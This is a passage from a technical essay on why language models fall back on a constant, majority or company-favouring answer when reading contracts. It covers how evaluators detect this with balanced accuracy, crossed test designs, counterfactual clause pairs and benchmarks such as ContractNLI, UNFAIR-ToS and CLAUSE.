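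Besides the ratio of common to rare examples, the difference between the classes mattered, and the number of rare examples probably did too. One collection had 110 common examples for each rare one, but its two classes were so distinct that the network learned both at the same rate. Another collection, with a ratio of 42 to 1, avoided the early collapse. A similar one with a ratio of 36 to 1 did not, probably because it had only seven rare examples. These were small networks without pretraining. A pretrained language model can probably already distinguish "full refund" from "no refund", so it may need fewer examples to get past the constant answer when the clause is plain. Pretraining is less likely to help with clauses that require comparing dates or applying an exception to an exception.

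A model that no longer gives the same answer every time may still not be reading the document. Any feature that correlates with the correct answer can reduce the remaining loss, including a company's name or a habit of punctuation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, argue that imbalances in legal text let models that rely on such features score as well as models that rely on the legally relevant facts. They found that Legal-BERT, a language model for legal text, kept 92 percent of its performance on human rights cases when it was given only about 5 percent of the words, many of them function words and punctuation marks. In one case, hiding a single square bracket changed its prediction from six violated articles to none. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural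 Language Understanding*, describe reading-comprehension models that picked up a shortcut in the first few training steps, which then affected their search for better features.

### When training stalls

Sometimes a model never stops giving the same answer to every input. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, examined BERT, an older language model that sometimes finished fine-tuning no more accurate than always guessing the most common class. In the failed runs they studied most closely, the training loss stayed near 0.693, so the model had not learned its training examples. The gradient of the loss had almost vanished before it reached the lower layers of the network.

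Mosbach and colleagues found that too little training time caused the failures that earlier researchers had blamed on small training sets. They cut three collections to 1,000 examples each, and many more runs failed when they trained for the usual three epochs. When they trained for as many steps as on the full collections, the failures almost disappeared. A model that gives two answers equal probability also has a loss of 0.693, so a model can get stuck on a constant prediction even when neither answer is much more common than the other.

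In *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026), DeBERTa-v3 gave the most common answer for every test item with high confidence, and adding retrieved evidence to the input changed none of its predictions. The paper attributes this to a very small, imbalanced training set in which the common class dominated the loss. But the model had trained for only a few epochs, and Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest that this could also have contributed, so it would be worth trying a longer run before attributing the failure to the imbalance alone.

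Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones, can make the model settle more firmly on the usual answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that ignores the contract scores best on the refund questions by always answering "no". Its expected score is then 0.90, compared with 0.82 if it answers "no" nine times in ten. This habit is hard to unlearn. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 percent on a contract that does grant refunds, the cross-entropy gradient on the log-odds of "yes" has a size of 0.99. The expected-reward gradient is 0.01 × 0.99, about a hundredth of that, because the model rarely tries "yes" and so rarely earns the reward for it.

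*Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a small mathematical example with two situations, each with its own best action. When the two situations were equally common, the model learned both actions. When one was much more common, the model developed a general preference for the action for that situation. This preference could outweigh the evidence for a long stretch of training, even though a policy that used the evidence would have received more reward. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that when the classes were not balanced, reinforcement learning on hospital records from the MIMIC collection led the model to over-predict the most common class until training collapsed.

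### The usual answer returns for unfamiliar documents

A network that has learned to use its input can still revert to the constant answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data, such as blurred photographs, sketches, or Amazon reviews by different customers. The less the test data resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions.

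Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the networks, particularly in the later layers, so the bias terms and other fixed parts determined more of the output. On their own, these fixed parts produced almost exactly the constant solution. However, images designed to fool a model moved its output away from the constant solution, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces, perhaps because a model trained to estimate age responded to the speckles as it would to wrinkles.

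For contracts, this would mean that a model could read ordinary refund clauses correctly and still answer "no" when a generous clause is worded strangely. The model's confidence might not reveal the problem. If 90 percent of the training answers were "no", a model that falls back on that frequency assigns "no" a probability of about 90 percent, which could be mistaken for confidence based on the clause. The problem is easier to see when the training answers are evenly split, because the same model would assign each answer about 50 percent.

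One-sided answers also undo a precaution that worked for Kang and colleagues, who trained models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is worth −3.5 on average, so models that reverted to the constant declined more often. On the refund questions, where 90% of the answers are "no", a blind "no" is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or +0.5, so the same scheme would make the model answer "no" when given an unfamiliar contract instead of declining.

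Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to a pretrained language model, Llama 2 7B, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned two versions of the model on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. The training data differed only in the answers to questions that the model had handled poorly before fine-tuning. Those answers were spread evenly over the four letters for the first version and split evenly between B and C for the second. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

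The default therefore followed the answers to the hard examples, not those in the collection as a whole. A separate experiment with trivia questions supports this. When the researchers used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar training questions, the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer who balances the answers in a set of contract questions could still teach a one-sided default if the easy contracts mostly favour the consumer and the difficult ones nearly all favour the company.

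### One-sided labels and one-sided prose

Unlike the training examples discussed so far, pretraining text has no answers attached, so cross-entropy applies to each next word instead. The best constant prediction is the overall frequency of each word in the language, which has nothing to do with companies or consumers. To do better, the model has to use the words that came before. If a contract promises refunds in its second paragraph, a model that takes this into account will predict the ninth paragraph better. Training on one-sided prose therefore doesn't encourage a model to ignore the document in the way that training on one-sided labels does.

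Such prose can still affect a yes/no answer, but less directly. The model must first learn to expect that contracts usually refuse refunds, and Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that recent models do form such expectations. A customer's question must then trigger that expectation, which must outweigh the refund clause in the prompt. Kolt's suggestion that GPT-3 picked up its lean in pretraining depends on all these steps. Du and colleagues trace shortcuts to skew in both pretraining data and task data, but their examples come from labelled datasets that crowd workers helped to write.

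Even with labels, most correct answers can favour one party without most of them being the same word. Suppose 90 percent of the correct answers in a fine-tuning set favour the company, but the questions are worded so that "yes" and "no" are equally common. A model that ignores both the question and the contract stays at a loss of 0.693. A model that uses the question to work out which answer favours the company, and assigns that answer a probability of 90 percent, reduces its loss to 0.325 without reading the contract. A model must learn to use the question before it can favour the company, so the experiments on the optimal constant solution are direct evidence about models that always say "no" but only indirect evidence about models that always side with the company.

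To isolate the effect of one-sided prose, researchers could pretrain several copies of a model on text that differs only in the share of contracts that favour companies, then fine-tune each copy on the same balanced questions. In their Llama 2 experiments, Kang and colleagues varied only the labels and kept every other detail of training fixed, including the pretraining text. Their results therefore can't show how much company-friendly prose would make a model lean towards companies, or whether any realistic amount would.

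A model can also pick up a bias toward one answer from its prompt, without any training. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common answer among the worked examples in a prompt, even when the new question needs a different one. This differs from Kolt's suggestion that company-friendly text around a clause swayed GPT-3, because that text was prose and contained no answers to copy.

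### Is it wrong to start from the usual answer?

A model that expects contracts to favour companies is often right. Suppose the prior odds on some point are 4 to 1 for the company, and a clause's wording is 20 times as common in contracts that favour the consumer as in those that favour the company. A model that follows Bayes' rule correctly arrives at 5 to 1 for the consumer. A second model with the same prior wrongly stays at 4 to 1 for the company only because it ignores the clause.

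A network can do this calculation by adding the logarithms of the odds. If positive numbers favor the consumer, the prior contributes −1.39 and the clause contributes +3.00, for a total of +1.61, which is 5 to 1 again. The bias term should hold the −1.39, so its early move towards the usual answer is in the correct direction. The model can go wrong if training ends before it has learned to give the clause its full weight. At 40 percent of that weight, the clause contributes only +1.20, and the model's answer still favors the company. The answer changes at about 46 percent. Between no weight and full weight, the model leans towards the usual answer enough to get weaker clauses wrong while getting plain ones right.

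The prior can be wrong too, if the model works on different contracts from those it learned from. If a consumer group uses the same model on contracts that favor each party equally often, a clause that is three times as common in consumer-friendly contracts should give odds of 3 to 1 for the consumer. A model that still assumes 4 to 1 for the company gets odds of 3 to 4 for the consumer and wrongly favors the company, although it weighed the clause correctly. A developer can fix this by correcting the prior, but in a model that gives the clause no weight, the same correction can only replace one constant answer with another.

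## Which simple checks show that a model is not reading?

Two checks can help a tester see whether a model is reading the document: working out what score is possible without it, and scoring questions separately according to which party the correct answer favours. These checks require only the model's answers, the correct answers and a note of which party each correct answer favours, so nobody has to rewrite a contract.

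### Scores that need no document

If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of questions with each correct answer, and N is the total, the formula for the majority-class baseline is:

majority-class baseline = max(n₁, n₂, …) / N

If a test puts the same question to many documents, the tester should calculate this for each question and average the results.

Random guessing is a much weaker comparison. In *Are LLM-based methods good enough for detecting unfair terms of service?*, Frasheri, Bakhtiarnia and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots 12 multiple-choice questions about the privacy policies of 220 online services. GPT-4 did best with 53.3 percent, compared with 24 percent for random guessing. They gave no majority-class baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common answer. If 60 percent of policies share the same answer to a question with four options, always choosing that answer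 scores 60 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. So we can't tell whether GPT-4 did better than a model that gave the usual answers without reading any policies.

The input-withheld baseline shows how much the documents help:

gain from the document = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

This is a net figure, as was GPT-3's gain from Kolt's contracts. If the documents turn 20 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones, the gain is zero even though 40 answers changed.

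It therefore helps to count the unchanged answers too. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, use a measure they call state-blindness:

state-blindness = questions answered the same with and without the input / N

A model can read every contract correctly and still have high state-blindness. Suppose it answers "no" whenever it isn't given the contract. If 90 percent of the correct answers on a test are "no", its state-blindness would be 90 percent. On an evenly split test it would be 50 percent, so a value near 100 percent there is strong evidence that a model isn't reading. Azizi and colleagues found such a value in one version of a support-ticket test, where Llama-3.1-8B made the same decision for every ticket and got 50 percent right.

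A model may behave oddly on an empty prompt because it is an unusual input. Azizi and colleagues' design therefore includes a run that pairs each question with another item's text. A model that reads should then answer from the wrong document and lose accuracy.

### Three models with similar accuracy

Suppose a test has 80 questions whose correct answer favours the company and 20 whose correct answer favours the consumer. The table compares a model that always favours the company, one that tends to, and one that is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

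| Model | Pro-company correct | Pro-consumer correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Answers favouring the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% | 44% | 100 |
| Leaning | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84% | 67.5% | 70% | 88 |
| Even | 68 of 80 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 85% | 85% | 80% | 71 |

Only five points of accuracy separate the three models, and the leaning model is just one point behind the even one. Accuracy by favoured party shows the difference at once. Balanced accuracy turns it into a single number by averaging the accuracies for the K classes, here two:

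balanced accuracy = (1/K) × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_K/n_K)

where c is the number of correct answers in a class and n is the number of questions in it. A constant answerer gets 1/K, or 50 percent with two classes, however one-sided the test is.

A confusion table shows which mistakes produced the score. This is the one for the leaning model:

| | Model favours the company | Model favours the consumer |
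|---|---|---|
| Correct answer favours the company | 76 | 4 |
| Correct answer favours the consumer | 12 | 8 |

Recall is the share of a class that the model finds, so for pro-consumer answers it is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of the model's answers of that kind that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each kind of answer, TP (true positives) is the number of times the model gave that answer correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of times it gave that answer wrongly, and FN (false negatives) is the number of times it failed to give that answer when it was correct. The leaning model's pro-consumer F1 is 16 / (16 + 4 + 12), or 50 percent, and its pro-company F1 is 90.5 percent. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is about 70 percent.

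The F1 score for the common class is nearly useless by itself. On pro-company answers, the constant model scores 88.9 percent, the leaning model 90.5 and the even model 90.1, so a tester who reported only that score would rank the leaning model first.

Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of questions, so scores from tests with different mixes aren't directly comparable. The even model's macro-F1 is 80 percent here but would be 85 percent on a test split equally between the parties. Its balanced accuracy would be 85 percent on both tests.

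The last column of the larger table, the rate at which each model favours the company, can be misleading. The correct answers favour the company 80 times, but the even model does so only 71 times, because it gets 12 pro-company questions wrong and only 3 pro-consumer ones. Someone who looked only at the totals might think it was biased towards consumers. Answer rates are most useful on a balanced test, where equal error rates cancel out.

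### Balancing the answer word and the party together

A model can lean towards one answer word or towards one party, so a balanced test has to include both "yes" and "no" answers that favour each party. One way to build it is to use questions where "yes" helps the consumer and questions where "yes" helps the company, and to find real contracts that make the correct answer to each question "yes" in some cases and "no" in others. For example, "yes" helps the consumer in "Can I get a refund?" and the company in "Can the company raise my price without telling me?"

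| | Correct answer is "yes" | Correct answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the company | Contract allows unannounced price rises | Contract refuses refunds |
| Favours the consumer | Contract grants refunds | Contract forbids unannounced price rises |

If each cell has 25 cases, a model that always answers "no" or always favours the company scores 50 percent. A model given only the question also scores 50 percent, because the correct answer to each question is "yes" as often as "no".

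Less careful designs leave a shortcut open:

| Design (100 questions) | Company, "yes" | Company, "no" | Consumer, "yes" | Consumer, "no" | Always "no" scores | Always favouring the company scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only answer words balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Only parties balanced | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% |
| Both balanced but not crossed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
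| Crossed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

The uncrossed design can't separate the two habits, although it looks fair because neither constant answer beats 50 percent. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of "no" questions and 70 percent of "yes" questions, regardless of party. On the uncrossed test it would score 90 percent for the company and 70 percent for the consumer, and a researcher would probably attribute the gap to one-sided contracts. On the crossed test it would score 80 percent for both.

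There is good evidence that the wording of the answer options affects a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for acquiescence bias, people's tendency in surveys to agree with a statement regardless of its content, in five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. The models did nine tasks that used legal texts. The prompts offered two named options, asked for "yes" or "no", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed. In English, switching from named options to "yes" or "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

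Braun's counts support the weaker conclusion that the wording of the choices clearly changed the answers, but in a direction that depended on the model and the question. "No" was the correct answer to about half the English yes/no questions. Three models gave it 62 or 63 percent of the time, but the other two gave it 41 and 29 percent. When Braun asked whether they disagreed, all five said "yes" more often than the correct answers warranted. Part of the rise in "no" also came from the version with named options, where four of the models had chosen the first option for 63 to 88 percent of questions.

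A model can give a constant answer because of the question's format, even when it is able to use the clause. Mistral-Small-24B had to say whether each of 1,246 contract clauses capped a party's liability, and half of them did. When the choices were "Cap" and "Uncapped", it answered "Cap" every time, perhaps because "Uncapped" is an odd description of a clause about something else, and scored 50 percent. When the choices were "yes" and "no", it scored 67 percent but missed 398 of the 623 caps.

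The scoring program can also make a model seem to give the same answer every time. For a smaller task, Braun's results list all five models as answering "Restricted" for all 84 clauses when the other option was "Unrestricted". The same models got at least 94 percent right when the options were "yes" and "no". The models may really have answered "Restricted" every time, but a program that searches for "restricted" would also find it inside "unrestricted". A tester who sees such a result should read some of the raw answers before concluding that the model is not reading the document.

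Azizi and colleagues found a cruder problem in four small models that return probabilities instead of text. Adding "Is it false that" to the start of a question should reverse the answer, but the probabilities hardly changed. One model's accuracy fell from 64 to 36 percent, almost exactly what happens if the model keeps its answers while the correct answers are reversed. A test that didn't mix original and reversed questions would have missed this.

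### How many questions does a ten-point gap need?

The usual formula for comparing two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of questions needed for each party:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If a model is right on 85 percent of pro-company questions and 75 percent of pro-consumer ones, n is 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 questions per party, so the whole test needs about 500. The same 10-point gap takes fewer questions to detect when accuracy is near 100 percent and more when it is near 50 percent. Detecting a gap between 95 and 85 percent takes about 140 per party, and between 65 and 55 percent about 370.

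A crossed test of 500 questions, with 125 in each cell, can detect a ten-point gap between the parties and a ten-point gap between "yes" and "no". An uneven test needs more questions. If 80 percent of them are pro-company, detecting the gap between 85 and 75 percent takes about 860 questions. Kolt's test, with 110 pro-company and 45 pro-consumer questions, would have had about a 28 percent chance of detecting that gap.

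A narrow margin of error on the overall score can hide this problem. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in Ukrainian, reports a margin of ±3.4 points for a task with 800 questions. If only 160 of those questions favoured one party, the margin for the score on those 160 would be about ±7.6 points.

All these figures hold only if the questions are independent, so asking a few questions about each of many contracts is better than Kolt's ten questions per contract.

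### UNFAIR-ToS: 89 percent for always answering "fair"

UNFAIR-ToS shows how badly accuracy can rank models on one-sided data. The dataset comes from *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018), which labelled the terms of 50 online platforms for eight kinds of clause that may be unfair under European law. *LexGLUE* (2021) made it a standard benchmark in which a model is given one sentence at a time and names the kinds of unfairness in it, if any.

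Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, used a simpler version in which each clause is either fair or unfair. Of its 9,414 clauses, 8,382 are fair, so always answering "fair" is right 89 percent of the time. They tested several OpenAI models without training them on the task. The figures below for fair clauses and balanced accuracy are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

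| Model | Accuracy | Unfair clauses caught | Fair clauses passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fair" | 89% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 89% | 74% | 81% |

The model that never finds an unfair clause has the highest accuracy. Accuracy is even more misleading for individual kinds of clause. Azizi and colleagues used three kinds for which "no" was correct about 97 percent of the time, and they balanced the classes before testing.

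Juttu and colleagues also report that fine-tuned BERT reached 88.9 percent accuracy, with 89.2 percent precision and recall on unfair clauses. Those three figures are possible together only if about half the test clauses were unfair. The OpenAI models' figures imply that about 11 percent were, so BERT's results aren't comparable with theirs. If BERT made mistakes at the same rates on the natural mix of clauses, its precision would fall to about 49 percent, because there would be far more fair clauses to flag by mistake. Its F1 on unfair clauses would fall from 89 to about 63 percent, not far above o3-mini's 58.

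A balanced test is good for detecting whether a model favors the usual answer, but it can overstate how well the model will perform on ordinary contracts. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found a similar problem outside law, where methods for reducing bias in language models gave fairer results on balanced samples than on data with realistic proportions. A tester should report both balanced accuracy and the precision expected when answers occur in the same proportions as in real contracts.

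Newer models can lean the other way, towards "unfair". *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 171 unfair clauses and 179 lawful ones that contained similar trigger words. With the legal rules in its prompt, the model flagged 95 percent of the unfair clauses but also 41 percent of the lawful ones. Its macro-F1 over three classes (two kinds of unfair clause and lawful ones) was 74.9 percent, against about 23 percent for always answering "lawful". Macro-F1 rose to 86.0 percent with 11 added, more-specific rules, which a stronger model had written based on mistakes on labelled examples.

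By contrast, *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, called too many clauses "clearly fair" and too few "clearly unfair". The prompts and categories differed, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. A single accuracy score would not show either tendency.

### ContractNLI: a usual answer for each statement

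The usual answer is harder to spot in *ContractNLI* because it changes from one question to the next. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, called hypotheses. One is "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." A model has to decide whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

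Since the statements never change, a model can learn the most common label for each and give it without reading the agreement. Koreeda and Manning found that this gives 67.4 percent accuracy, but an F1 of only 8.3 percent on contradictions, which are rare. Their best BERT-based system reached 87.5 percent accuracy and an F1 of 35.7 percent on contradictions.

They also replaced each statement with an arbitrary symbol and trained the system again. Accuracy fell only to 84.9 percent. The system hardly needed the wording of the statements, because it could learn which contract language went with each of the 17 symbols. It still received the agreements, so this result doesn't mean it had stopped reading them.

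Splitting accuracy by label revealed a weakness in cases where a general rule and the exception that reverses it appear in different parts of an agreement. In those cases, the system got 90 percent right when the correct label was the common one for that statement, and none right when it was the rare one. Only 6 percent of these cases had rare labels, so the zero probably comes from a handful of examples. Even so, an overall accuracy of about 85 percent would have hidden the weakness.

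The choice of baseline matters for newer results too. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models, all small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware, without training them on the task. Their majority baseline always answers that the agreement supports the statement, and gets 46.3 percent. All ten models beat it. The per-statement baseline of 67.4 percent is much harder to beat:

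| Model or baseline | Accuracy | F1 on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for every statement | 46.3% | 0% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 57.5% | 11.0% |
| Most common label for each statement | 67.4% | 8.3% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 68.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | 44.3% |

Ministral-3 3B scores ten points below the per-statement baseline, but that doesn't prove that it ignored the agreements. The baseline is calculated from the correct labels, which the models had never seen, so a model could read the agreements, though badly, and still score below it. Ministral-3 8B has nearly the same accuracy as the baseline but a contradiction F1 about four times as high, so it must be doing something other than repeating each statement's usual label. Gemma-4 26B did best in the main comparison, and reached 82.7 percent when Baratov and colleagues changed its output settings. These results don't cover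 much stronger models.

### What a good score leaves open

A high score without the document may reflect memorized text. Lippi and colleagues chose well-known services, including Amazon, Google and Netflix, so a recent model may be recalling their actual clauses instead of relying on what contracts usually contain. Naming the company seemed to help GPT-3 in Kolt's test, so a tester can repeat the run with the name removed. If the score drops to the majority-class baseline, the name was probably triggering recall. Contracts written after the model's training are a safer test, as long as they don't repeat earlier versions.

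A good balanced score doesn't show which part of the document the model used. Guha and colleagues turned ContractNLI into separate yes/no tasks for LegalBench. For each statement, the "yes" examples are excerpts that support it, and the "no" examples are a mix of excerpts that contradict it and random excerpts that belong to other statements. A model can reject the random excerpts by their subject alone, so it could score well on a balanced version of such a task without distinguishing clauses that permit something from clauses that forbid it. To test whether it can make that distinction, a tester has to keep the subject the same and change only the words that decide the answer.

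## What does changing one clause reveal?

Changing one clause shows whether a model's answer depends on that clause. A tester reverses the contract term that settles a question, leaves everything else alone and asks the question again. If the model's answer stays the same, the model either missed the term or gave it too little weight.

The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The pair below uses the same question for both versions: "Under this contract, can the company charge my card for extra services without asking me?"

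| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "We may charge your saved card for extra services without notice." | "We may charge your saved card for extra services only with your prior agreement." |
| Correct answer | "Yes", which favours the company | "No", which favours the consumer |
| Model that always favours the company | "Yes" (right) | "Yes" (wrong) |
| Model that always answers "no" | "No" (wrong) | "No" (right) |
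| Model that reads the clause | "Yes" (right) | "No" (right) |

Version B is a realistic term. When Kolt collected the New York Times's terms, they contained a similar promise.

Each constant model gets one version right, so it scores 50 percent on the individual items however many pairs there are. Pair consistency gives credit only when both answers are right:

pair consistency = pairs with both versions answered correctly / all pairs

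Both constant models score zero, because one answer can't be correct for both versions. Even a coin-flipper would score about 25 percent.

Accuracy on the two versions limits pair consistency but doesn't determine it. If a model is right on a share a of the A versions and a share b of the B versions, its pair consistency is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. A model that is right on 75 percent of each version could have a pair consistency anywhere from 50 to 75 percent.

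If the model also gives probabilities, a pair can help distinguish a lean toward one answer from a failure to read the clause. In the earlier example, the model expects the company to win at odds of 4 to 1, and the clause shifts those odds by a factor of 20. If versions A and B are equally plain, the log-odds in the company's favour are 1.39 + 3.00 = 4.39 for version A and 1.39 − 3.00 = −1.61 for version B. The midpoint, 1.39, is the lean, and half the distance between them, 3.00, is the weight the model gave the clause. If the model gave the clause only 40 percent of that weight, the log-odds would be 2.59 and 0.19. Both favour the company, so the model would fail the pair even though it had used the clause. If the model had ignored the clause, the distance would be zero.

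### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed the method on film reviews and captions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews with only the necessary changes, keeping each review coherent. One worker changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" in describing a scene, and three stars to eight. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the original reviews, got 80 percent of the originals right but only 51 percent of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. A small neural network fell from 79.3 to 55.7 percent, while BERT fell only from 87.4 to 82.2 percent.

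Their other task is closer to reading a contract. As in ContractNLI, a model decides whether a text (the premise) supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to make each of the other two answers correct, as a tester would change a contract and repeat the question. BERT's accuracy fell from 72.2 percent on the original premises to 39.7 percent on the rewritten ones. Training on 500,000 examples instead of 1,670 raised these figures to 90.4 and 54.3 percent, but left a gap of 36 points.

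Kaushik and colleagues also trained a network that was given only the hypothesis. It got 69 percent of the original pairs right but only 15.4 percent of those with revised premises, far below the one third expected from guessing. Because the network wasn't given the premise, its answer was the same for the original and both revisions. When that answer was right for the original, it was wrong for both revisions. In the other 31 percent of cases, it was right for one of the two revisions, which gives an accuracy of 15.5 percent on the revised pairs. By the same calculation, BERT's accuracy would have fallen from 72.2 percent to about 14 percent if it had never changed its answers. It scored 39.7 percent, so it was using the premises some of the time.

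*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small changes to its test items that usually changed the correct answer. A contrast set is the group of edited versions around one original. A model passes only if it gets the original and every edited version right, so pair consistency is the same measure applied to an original and a single edited version. On yes/no questions about short passages, a strong model's accuracy fell from 86.1 percent on the original items to 71.1 percent on the edited ones, and it passed 59 percent of the sets. On questions that required counting and arithmetic, another strong model's F1 score fell by nearly 26 points.

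The edited items weren't much harder for people. Members of the team tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members had edited, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

The film reviews in this study came in pairs, an original and an edited version with the opposite correct verdict. BERT got 6.2 percent of the originals and 15.8 percent of the edited reviews wrong, and it made at least one mistake in 22.2 percent of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22 percent, which is nearly the same as the share of failed pairs, so almost every failed pair must have contained just one mistake. In those pairs, BERT gave both versions the same verdict.

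One of the lowest scores came from a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs with "demanded". The parser got both versions right only 17.3 percent of the time, although it had scored 95.7 percent on a standard benchmark. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it had a fixed preference for each combination of words and could almost never change it to suit the rest of the phrase. The preferred answer varied from sentence to sentence, as the usual label in ContractNLI varies from statement to statement, so counting the parser's answers wouldn't have revealed these preferences.

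They also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that the model makes mistakes near that example, but a model that passes may still make mistakes there, since nobody can write every possible variation.

### What has to stay the same

A pair is informative only if the deciding term is the only relevant difference. In the example above, version B is slightly longer and contains the phrase "prior agreement", so a model could pass by matching keywords. A stricter pair would use "without your prior agreement" in one version and "only with your prior agreement" in the other. Both versions would then contain the phrase, so the model would have to interpret the words around it.

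Editing the clause in place is also safer than rewriting the passage, because rewriting can change the sentence structure and the position of the evidence as well as the fact. For this reason, *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning from supplied documents, fills shared templates with either real or invented facts.

A lawyer then has to check the new answer against the whole contract. If another clause provides that customers agree in advance to all future charges when they open an account, the words "only with your prior agreement" may not change the answer. The question needs the words "under this contract" because the law may forbid a charge that the contract allows. The lawyer must also make sure the answer key doesn't rely on ordinary business practice. The annotation guidelines in *Know Your Limits* (2026) give the example "The provider may terminate the agreement." That sentence leaves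 open whether the provider must give advance notice, even if providers usually give it.

Edits that shouldn't change the answer, such as replacing "without notice" with "without notifying you", show how often the model changes its answer for no good reason. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests predictions of statutes and sentences with separate sets of edits that should and shouldn't change the result. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) reworded questions about human rights cases without changing their meaning, and five small open models changed their verdicts in 14 to 23 percent of cases.

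Finally, the tester should reverse clauses in both directions. Most real clauses about charges or refunds probably favour the company, so the easy course is to reverse those and stop. But a model may have seen the real contract during training and be answering from memory, and that looks just like favouring the company until the tester also reverses some clauses that favour the consumer:

| Model | Real clause, favours company | Reversed to favour consumer | Real clause, favours consumer | Reversed to favour company |
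|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours the company | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Remembers the real contract | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Reads the clause | Right | Right | Right | Right |

### CLAUSE and the search for planted flaws

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of altered contracts, which tests a different skill. It contains more than 7,500 altered files made from about 1,100 contracts in ContractNLI and in CUAD, a set of commercial contracts. The files contain roughly 24,000 alterations in ten categories. The categories cover five kinds of flaw (ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistency), each divided by whether it conflicts with another part of the contract or with the law.

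Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations. Its prompts gave it a role, such as senior compliance officer, and included worked examples. One example changes a clause that guarantees employees the meal breaks required by law into one that encourages them to take breaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each alteration was a strong contradiction, using the text of the relevant statute where there was one, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. A legal expert confirmed that the ten categories were realistic. Three experts in language processing, not law, checked a quarter of the alterations and accepted 98.6 percent.

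The researchers gave four models original and altered contracts and asked whether each contained a discrepancy. The table shows the results for one category, commercial contracts with an ambiguity that conflicts with the law. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Altered contracts flagged | Originals flagged |
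|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 41.2% | 48% | about 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | 53.5% | 69% | about 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.2% | 60.8% | 77% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 63.7% | 92% | about 95% |
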